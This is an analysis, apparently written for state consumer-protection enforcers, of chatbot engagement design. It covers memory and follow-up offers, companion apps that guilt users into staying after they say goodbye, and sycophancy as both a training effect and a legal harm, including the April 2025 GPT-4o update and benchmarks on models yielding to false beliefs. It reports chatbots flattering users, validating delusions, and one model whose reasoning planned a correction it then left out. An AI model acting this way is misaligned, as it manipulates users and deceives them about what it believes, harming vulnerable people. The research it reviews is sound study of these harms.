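The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT's well-documented memory feature draws users "further and further into engagement" by simulating a personal connection. That effect is not well documented, and the best available experiment gives the claim limited support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, and gave some of them a version that remembered earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the memory, and it made the model seem slightly more like a friend, but it had no effect on how engaging or likeable they found the model. Memory might matter more over a year than over twenty short sessions, but a state would need evidence of that.

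ChatGPT also often ends a reply by offering to do more. Florida alleges that these offers are meant to prolong conversations, which gives OpenAI more training data and leads users towards more expensive subscriptions. The offers are easy to observe, so the dispute is about their purpose and effect. Some are helpful, such as offering to turn a recipe into a shopping list, but others encourage delusions, as in one chat log where the chatbot asked whether to explore a user's idea about machine sentience "more deeply" and called it "a huge potential angle".

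Removing all such invitations could also do harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested an open model, OLMo 2, on messages from people who seemed at risk of suicide. The model invited them to continue only 14% of the time, and did so less often as the conversation went on. The researchers see this as withdrawal from someone who needs help.

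A notification can restart a conversation after the user has left. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training its customisable chatbots to message people first. Meta confirmed this and said a chatbot would follow up only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages. Florida's list of unfair practices does not mention notifications, which is a little surprising. They are the simplest of these features to investigate because the company's logs record which notifications brought people back.

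### Emotional language and dependence

A chatbot may also hold people's attention by behaving like a friend. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how readily language models do this in *DarkBench*. They wrote 660 prompts, partly with AI, to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that steer or impair users' choices for the company's benefit. They collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models and used three of those models as judges. In the "user retention" category, which covers friend-like behavior, the judges flagged 77% of replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o scored 84%.

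The category's name is misleading because the test measured attempts to foster a sense of friendship, not whether users came back. The prompts were also designed to provoke the behaviour, so 77% is not the rate in ordinary conversations. The researchers could not systematically test finished products such as ChatGPT, which add private instructions to the model, and the models they did test are now old. Newer tests are more realistic. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one, ImpactBench, that simulates multi-turn conversations and tries to assess the effects on people. DarkBench is still useful to a state because it found that models differed widely on the same prompts, so this kind of friendliness is not simply an unavoidable result of building a chatbot.

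*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages between chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, and 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. The paper contrasts this finding with companies' claims that they do not optimise for time spent. But the romantic messages may not have caused the longer conversations, because someone who is already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

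Kirk and colleagues tested causation by varying a chatbot's warmth and randomly assigning people to different versions. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. People who talked to the warm versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and they became more interested in seeking AI companionship.

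Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which is close to the difference between compulsive and pleasant use. Of all participants, 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. Warmth accounts for only some of these cases. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

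This is probably the best evidence that a design choice can create a desire to return that enjoyment doesn't explain. It is weaker evidence of injury, because the warm versions had no detectable benefit or harm to participants' emotional or social health, and sadness at the end of a month-long study is much milder than addiction. But the participants were adults in a supervised study who talked for five to ten minutes a day, so the results may understate the risk to a lonely person who talks for hours.

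OpenAI helped to run the trial that Florida cites on loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels.

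However, participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and inclined to talk to the chatbot for longer. Average use was only 5.32 minutes a day. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

The groups that the researchers assigned at random complicate Florida's account, because the version people used longest did not have the worst results. People given the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text, but they were less emotionally dependent at the end once the researchers adjusted for usage time. Still, four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, so the company has known since at least March 2025 that heavy use is associated with dependence.

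*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a more recent survey that followed people outside the laboratory, reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The analysis covers 439 participants who completed a follow-up survey. Those who had used a chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Like the finding about heavy use in the OpenAI trial, these results are correlational.

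### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. The company argues that people will want to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them.

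A flat monthly subscription fee does not reward longer conversations as advertising can, but it does reward retention. Someone who returns every night out of loneliness renews as reliably as someone who returns to write software, so return visits are no better than time spent at distinguishing useful from compulsive use.

Chatbot companies also sell subscriptions by limiting free use. ChatGPT's free version, for example, offers less computing power than the paid ones. This is an ordinary sales method, and a limit that interrupts a very long session might even help a compulsive user. The situation is different if the chatbot first creates the need that the subscription is supposed to meet. Florida says this happened when ChatGPT told Allan Brooks to upgrade so that he could develop his imaginary discovery. In a January 2025 complaint to the FTC, advocacy groups made a related allegation that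 the companion app Replika showed users blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the paid version.

OpenAI had an internal goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed it, and losing subscribers remained a problem, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Almost any company has targets of this kind.

A more damaging New York Times investigation, published in November 2025, reported that OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update after tests showed that it made people more likely to return each day, despite concerns from staff who had reviewed its behaviour. OpenAI later withdrew the update. The investigation also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

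The evidence suggests that return visits influenced which model OpenAI released, and that a model can score better on that measure while getting worse in other ways. It doesn't prove that OpenAI lied about time spent, because the reported goals concern how many people return. If OpenAI's records also contained a target for conversation length, its public statement would be open to a simple deception claim.

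OpenAI began showing break reminders in August 2025. One reads, "You've been chatting for a while — is this a good time for a break?", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. The company said it would keep adjusting them so that they "feel natural and helpful" (9to5Mac, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 2025). Some state laws now require reminders in certain cases. Reminders are inexpensive and probably harmless, but a state should ask how many people stop chatting after seeing one, because a reminder that nearly everyone dismisses would be poor evidence that users can avoid the harm.

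### Companion apps and the goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the chatbot a last chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers looked for replies that used guilt, hints of something worth staying for, or similar pressure.

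| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a well-being app. Including it lowers the average to 31%. Both figures describe the apps as they were in 2025 and come from conversations with a simulated new user.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Those who received the neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who received "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. Those told that the chatbot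 existed only for them and needed them stayed for 42 seconds.

Curiosity kept people chatting after the "one more thing" reply, and anger led them to send more messages after several of the others. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite to the chatbot.

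An important weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. Participants were also paid and had met the companion only 15 minutes earlier. The study shows that a single sentence can delay people from leaving, but not that it harms them or brings them back the next day.

### Is the reply unfair?

A state suing a companion app company over these replies under the modern unfairness test first has to connect them to something the company decided. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from deliberate instructions, from training or from neither, and on some apps they may come from characters that users wrote. But a company can find the replies by testing its app with a few hundred goodbyes, and leaving them in place once it knows about them is a decision.

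Substantial injury is the hardest element to prove. The "one more thing" reply took up about 82 seconds of each person's time. If an app sent it a million times a day, that would add up to nearly 23,000 hours, and the FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. In the Neovi case, the court counted the time and trouble of recovering money lost to fraud. Here, users may not have minded spending some of the 82 seconds satisfying their curiosity. The state would have a much stronger case with company records showing that the replies kept people up at night, led them to buy subscriptions or made it harder for them to quit.

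Users can avoid the injury in a single conversation by closing the app, as the company will argue, and most people in the experiment did leave within a couple of minutes. However, the reply arrives after the user has decided to leave, which is the choice the law expects them to make, and it works by interfering with that choice. The less obvious tactics are also the least likely to make people want to abandon the app. In a further experiment with 1,137 adults, the clingy and controlling replies made people much more inclined to abandon it. The "one more thing" reply did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

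The state has a strong case on benefits. Companion apps may well comfort lonely people, although in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) loneliness also fell over the week in the control group. But that comfort is a benefit of the app as a whole, and the state is challenging only the app's reply when a user says goodbye. A companion can say that it enjoyed the conversation and wish the user goodnight without pleading with them to stay. Flourish used none of these tactics in 200 goodbyes, so the alternative is practical.

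A court order that bans chatbots from pressuring users to stay after they say goodbye should make one exception. If the goodbye sounds like a suicide note, the chatbot should try to keep the user talking and direct them to help.

The state would probably win on benefits, have a fair chance on avoidability, and lose on injury unless the company's own data showed harm beyond lost seconds. In a state that uses the older test, it could also argue that exploiting a lonely person's politeness is oppressive. A state can't use these figures against ChatGPT, because De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps, not general assistants. To learn how ChatGPT responds to a goodbye, a state could repeat the audit in a few days without a subpoena.

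## Sycophancy as a model property and as a legal harm

A chatbot can also give people a reason to return by telling them they are right. This behavior, called sycophancy, is one of the subjects of the 42-state subpoena to OpenAI. It is harder to challenge in court than a notification or a message pleading with the user to stay, because it occurs across millions of replies that nobody at the company wrote.

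### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they plan to put their savings into a café and asks whether the plan is sound. The plan depends on twice as many customers as the street can supply. A polite reply thanks them and points out the problem. An empathetic reply recognises how much the café means to them and still points out the problem. A sycophantic reply calls the plan excellent because the user clearly hopes it is.

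The chatbot might also approve the plan because it miscalculated the rent, which is an ordinary error. A tester can usually distinguish this from sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion and keeping the facts the same. If the user now says they expect the café to fail, a chatbot that merely got the rent wrong will approve the plan again, whereas a sycophantic one will start listing the risks. Sycophancy also differs from obedience. A chatbot that writes a glowing sales pitch is doing what the user requested if they asked for a pitch, but not if they asked for an honest opinion.

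These distinctions are less clear in personal conversations. A widow who says she should have called the ambulance sooner may need comfort more than an answer about whether she is right. A rule against all unearned reassurance would make chatbots worse, so a state has to object to something narrower, such as approval that leads people to act on a false belief.

### How training on approval produces it

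Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can produce sycophancy if the people who compare answers sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees and admires the wall, while another politely explains that nobody could see it from there. A hundred raters choose between the two. Thirty know or look up the facts, and all of them choose the correct answer. The other seventy go by how the answers read, and 55 of them choose the agreeable one, so the wrong answer wins by 55 votes to 45.

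Training can turn that narrow majority into a strong tendency. The developer uses the votes to fit a second model that scores answers. In the standard formula, a 55–45 split among 100 raters gives the agreeable answer a lead of about 0.2 points (the natural logarithm of 55/45). Further training then multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving that answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is a number the developer sets to control how far the chatbot may drift from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to give the agreeable answer half the time would now give it 88% of the time.

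*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described this mechanism and found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would prefer in a large set of human comparisons. People, and the scoring models trained on their choices, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Some sycophancy was present before the assistants were trained on human preferences, so human approval is not the only cause. The assistants are long obsolete, but the paper is still useful to a state because it appeared eighteen months before the best-known failure of this kind.

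### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had offered its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT since May 2024 and updated it several times. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff normally test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up and penalised it for those they gave a thumbs-down.

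Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a made-up example, suppose a correct answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering wrong answer scores 0 and 0.9. If the two scores count equally, the correct answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.45. If approval counts for 70% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.63 to 0.58.

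OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
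| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone. OpenAI had to choose between acting on the testers' concerns and relying on the good results of the user trial. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

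The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On May 2 it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

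These accounts are unusually candid, but they come from OpenAI, whose conduct is at issue. They don't mention what the New York Times later reported, that tests had shown the update made people more likely to come back each day. They do list usage patterns among what OpenAI measures in such trials, which is consistent with that report.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The Innovation Attorney attributes the retirement to sycophancy, but OpenAI's notice (2026) attributes it to low use, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. The notice also acknowledges that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and says their feedback shaped its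 successors. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A state would therefore have trouble presenting the retirement as an admission that the model was defective.

### How researchers measure it

One way to measure sycophancy is to compare a chatbot's verdicts with people's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The Decoder recounts one case in which a person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Overall, the models endorsed users'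 actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the user in 51% of the disputes where the forum had judged the user to be at fault.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used a test that depends much less on anyone's moral views. This matters because a company could object that Reddit voters are not the measure of good advice. The researchers described the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and required a one-word verdict each time. A model that tells both people they are not at fault has contradicted itself. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of quarrels through the interface for software developers and in 43% on the company's public website.

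That gap was unusual. Across the four products tested, the public versions were generally more sycophantic than the developer versions, sometimes by a wide margin. This matters in a consumer case because nearly all earlier studies tested the developer versions, which ordinary customers don't use. The difference also suggests that the instructions and settings a company adds to its public product can change how sycophantic it is.

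A third method is to keep arguing with the model. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a user who is confidently mistaken and pushes back for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note was missing from the reply.

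The table gives the share of 100 conversations in which each model ended up stating the user's false belief, or a stereotype, as fact:

| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

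The figures for false beliefs include a few questions, between two and eight per model, that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. Few people would argue with a chatbot about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the figures don't show how often this happens in everyday use. But the test resembles the long conversations in which people have talked themselves and a chatbot into a delusion. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, which is good evidence that the models didn't collapse for lack of knowledge. Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions more often than other tactics did.

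It is unclear whether sycophancy is declining. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 questions to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and they found no trend since 2024. But an earlier study that Klem and Peters describe scored overt praise in long ChatGPT conversations at 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. Companies may have reduced overt praise without making their models much more likely to argue the other side.

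Two analyses of real conversations have become prominent in the litigation. In one, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the chat logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Adler used automated classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop and publish, so the company had tools that could have detected the pattern. The figures describe one extreme case, which Adler chose because it had gone wrong.

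The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Florida treats this as a sign of sycophancy, but it is weak evidence because "yes" is the right answer to many questions, such as whether ChatGPT can translate a letter. The conversations also may not be typical, since users had made them public through sharing links. The false claims that ChatGPT made in some of them are more troubling. For example, it called school shootings a "perfect tool for the deep state".

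### What sycophancy does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers set one version to endorse users about as often as commercial chatbots do, and another to push back. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other version, and were about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

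The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In those experiments, a warm, human-like style made no significant difference, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply. The reply's agreement with the participant seems to have mattered more than its tone.

All three experiments measured people's stated intentions shortly after reading or chatting, not whether they later apologised. They also compared a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one, so they can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. A friend who has heard only one person's account may be just as quick to agree with that person.

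Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot. They asked 1,510 American adults to make decisions from economics and related fields, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the participant's leaning. If participants had taken that support at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

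Instead, their choices moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the opposite. Participants also became somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The likely explanation is that the chatbot's slanted replies still contained useful information, and that people allowed for the slant. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it neither brought choices significantly closer together nor drove them apart.

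These results are compatible with Cheng's, because a sycophantic chatbot can be better than none and still be worse than a franker one. The two studies also involved very different decisions. Someone choosing between a savings account and an investment fund can use the one opposing argument that a flattering chatbot provides, but someone who wants to hear that a quarrel was their sister's fault may ignore it. Neither study tested people with delusions or conversations that lasted for weeks, so they provide little evidence about a case like Brooks's.

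### The letter of December 9, 2025

Six months before the subpoena, the attorneys general set out their position on sycophancy in a letter to thirteen companies, including large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and makers of companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika (Attorneys General, 2025). Forty-two attorneys general signed it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Florida and Oregon were among them, as were five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. California and Texas did not sign.

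The letter defines sycophancy as a model's behaviour when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval". The model may do this by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers. The letter's examples include excessive flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". Much of this wording comes from OpenAI's May 2 account, which makes the definition hard for the company to dispute. But it also means the states' own text includes OpenAI's best excuse, that the behaviour was unintended.

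In the letter, a "delusional output" is one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning of "delusional" and would cover even a wrong train time. The definition is a poor basis for liability because no company can prevent every false answer.

The attorneys general then call sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns, citing DarkBench, the test that includes friend-like behaviour. The label fits a chatbot that flatters someone into buying a subscription, but less so if the company gains nothing from the flattery or did not know about it. A benchmark's categories also have no legal force, so a state would still have to prove that the practice was deceptive, unfair or unconscionable.

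According to the letter, state laws require companies:

- to warn users of relevant risks
- to avoid marketing defective products
- to refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices
- to protect children's privacy online.

The duty to avoid unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices is the only one at the core of a UDAP law. The duties on warnings and defects come mostly from product liability law, which raises harder questions about causation and whether a chatbot is a product. The attorneys general add that some conversations may break criminal laws, such as those against encouraging suicide, or rules against giving mental-health advice without a licence. They also mention Maryland and Vermont laws on designing online services for children.

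The letter makes sixteen demands, which fall into five groups:

- **Testing and outside scrutiny (three demands).** Companies should test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and commit to publishing safety results before each launch. They should accept independent audits and child-safety assessments, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish without the company's approval.
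- **Management (five).** Companies should adopt policies on these outputs and train everyone who provides human feedback. They should have policies against dark patterns, separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety, and name responsible executives, with safety counting in performance reviews. They should protect employees and contractors who raise concerns.
- **Information for users (two).** A warning should stay visible on the screen where people type. Companies should also promptly notify anyone exposed to a potentially harmful output.
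- **Action after release (four).** Companies should recall a product if they can't stop dangerous outputs, and publish incident logs and response times. They should report on the data they use and on where their models may show bias, sycophancy or delusions. They should also publish a protocol for when they will report conversations about drugs, violence or self-harm to professionals, police or parents.
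- **Children (two).** Companies should block unlawful outputs on children's accounts, such as encouragement of drug use or self-harm, and adapt conversations to the user's age.

Some of these demands are practical, since OpenAI had already shown that it could recall a model within about a day and had promised tests for sycophancy seven months earlier. Others do not address the cause of the sycophancy. For example, training the people who rate answers would have done little about the GPT-4o update, where the new training signal came from ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. And if every model is sycophantic to some degree, a duty to notify everyone exposed could mean notifying nearly all users, who would soon ignore the notices.

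The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, and to arrange meetings. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong said he expected attorneys general to remain active on the subject, in a statement accompanying his office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Thirteen days after the deadline, OpenAI published a notice about GPT-4o in which it described new controls for a chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm and promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". The promise suggests that the company was also hearing complaints that its chatbot was too cautious.

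### Is it a business practice, and did the company know?

A state that calls sycophancy unfair first has to identify something the company did. OpenAI's obvious objection is that it never intended ChatGPT to be sycophantic. The letter supports this objection by referring to sycophancy "unintended by the developer". Florida signed that letter, so OpenAI can quote it against what the state told a court less than six months later, that sycophancy was a feature designed to manipulate users into longer conversations and that ChatGPT's reluctance to say "no" was purposeful.

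Florida could avoid the contradiction with a narrower claim that does not require a court to decide whether anyone wanted the model to be sycophantic. Many UDAP laws do not require intent, so a state can define the practice as releasing a model trained on user approval without testing it for sycophancy. OpenAI has admitted both the training and the lack of testing.

But a claim limited to the April update would cover only a few days. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before the update, and Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. Florida blurs this distinction by applying OpenAI's admission about the update to GPT-4o as a whole. The dates also weaken OpenAI's position. OpenAI had told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced responses", and that version then agreed with Brooks for three weeks. A state could therefore challenge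 the decision to keep selling GPT-4o after April 2025 and question whether OpenAI had described it truthfully.

The evidence of what OpenAI knew also changes at that point. Before the release, the company had the published research, its own internal discussions and some testers' vague discomfort, although its test results were good. That might support a charge of carelessness, but it does not show that anyone knew the update would harm people. After May 2, the company had described the risks in writing, including risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. The December letter gave twelve other companies similar notice. A practice can generally be unfair whether or not the company knew of the harm, but in a state such as Florida, civil penalties depend on what the company knew or should have known.

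### Is the injury substantial, and did sycophancy cause it?

The letter links sycophantic and delusional outputs to deaths, hospitalisations for psychosis, domestic violence and poisoning. These harms are serious, but several don't look like results of sycophancy. In the poisoning case, a man replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, which seems more like a case of bad information. A retired man from New Jersey died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had claimed to be real, which is closer to deception. A model that explains how to tie a noose has failed to refuse a dangerous request, but it may not have flattered the user.

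Sycophancy is a much better explanation when a chatbot confirms a false belief that the user has questioned. The letter quotes one chatbot's reassurance that "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". Even then, the company can argue that the illness came first. In the suit by Adam Raine's family, OpenAI has denied causing his death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if both claims are true, some replies could have made matters worse, but a state would need expert evidence to show that they did.

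For ordinary users, a state could rely on Cheng's experiments, but a court may not treat a weaker intention to apologise as a consumer injury. The person who doesn't receive the apology may be worse off than the user. OpenAI would cite Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a sycophantic chatbot improved people's decisions on average. The state could reasonably answer that unfairness law can protect a minority whom a practice seriously harms, even if most customers benefit from the product. It would then have to show how large that minority is. Records of people who paid for subscriptions or spent money on projects that a chatbot had praised would be more useful than another survey of attitudes.

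### Can users avoid it, and do they want it?

People may not recognise sycophancy when an adviser agrees with them. In one of Cheng's experiments, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective. An on-screen warning may therefore not be enough, especially since learning that a reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect. A specific warning about flattery might work better, but those experiments did not test one.

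Conlon and Schwardmann again provide the strongest evidence on the other side. Their participants seem to have discounted the chatbot's support, and its advice narrowed the gap between opposing choices more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. Experience may therefore give many adults some protection, but it is less likely to help someone who is manic or who has talked only to a chatbot for a week. OpenAI also lets people choose a less friendly tone, but this is a poor safeguard if the harm comes from the chatbot agreeing with them.

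OpenAI's best defence may be that customers like sycophantic chatbots. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Subscribers also campaigned to get GPT-4o back. A consumer-protection office should be cautious about removing something consumers want, since it could impose its own taste in conversation on them.

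However, a person can prefer a reply without benefiting from it, just as a patient may prefer a doctor who never mentions smoking. People also seem to like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The study helps OpenAI by weakening the claim of widespread injury, but it also suggests that extra flattery has little value to weigh against any harm.

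A state would want to show that a company can reduce harmful agreement and keep the warmth that people like. Cheng's experiments support this, because agreement changed people's judgements whether the reply was warm or neutral. But Klem and Peters cite research in which making a model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Warmth and agreement are easier to separate in written replies than in training, and a company that trains too hard against agreement may produce a chatbot that argues with grieving users.

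### How much agreement is too much?

The hardest objection for a state to answer is that nobody has established a normal level of sycophancy. Klem and Peters note that two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One benchmark mainly tested whether models gave in on facts, and the other whether they protected the user's self-image. A company could therefore pass one state's test and fail another's. Since all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison were sycophantic, OpenAI could also ask why it alone should pay penalties for a fault the whole industry shares.

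A state does not need a universal standard for sycophancy if it chooses its case carefully. For example, a model that tells both sides of a quarrel that they are blameless is inconsistent by any standard. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in to false beliefs within five turns half as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a court need not accept that the worst result is unavoidable.

The most useful baseline would be the company's own previous model. Suppose the company's records showed that a new version endorsed users' delusions twice as often as the old one, that staff knew this, and that the company released it because more people came back each day. The state could then ask a court to judge the decision to release it, without asking the court to decide how agreeable a chatbot should be.

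## Advertising inside chatbot conversations

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there, and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising could bias answers towards whoever paid, much as sycophancy biases them towards what the user wants to hear. Even if it doesn't, it lets sellers reach people while they are describing their debts or their health. States have firmer rules for advertising than for sycophancy because regulators have dealt with disguised advertising for decades.

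### Which chatbots carry advertising

ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, but not to subscribers on more expensive plans. Free users can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a labelled ad below a reply and a newer format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image.

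OpenAI always uses the current conversation to help choose an ad. If the user has personalisation on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and which ads the user has clicked or hidden. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not the conversations.

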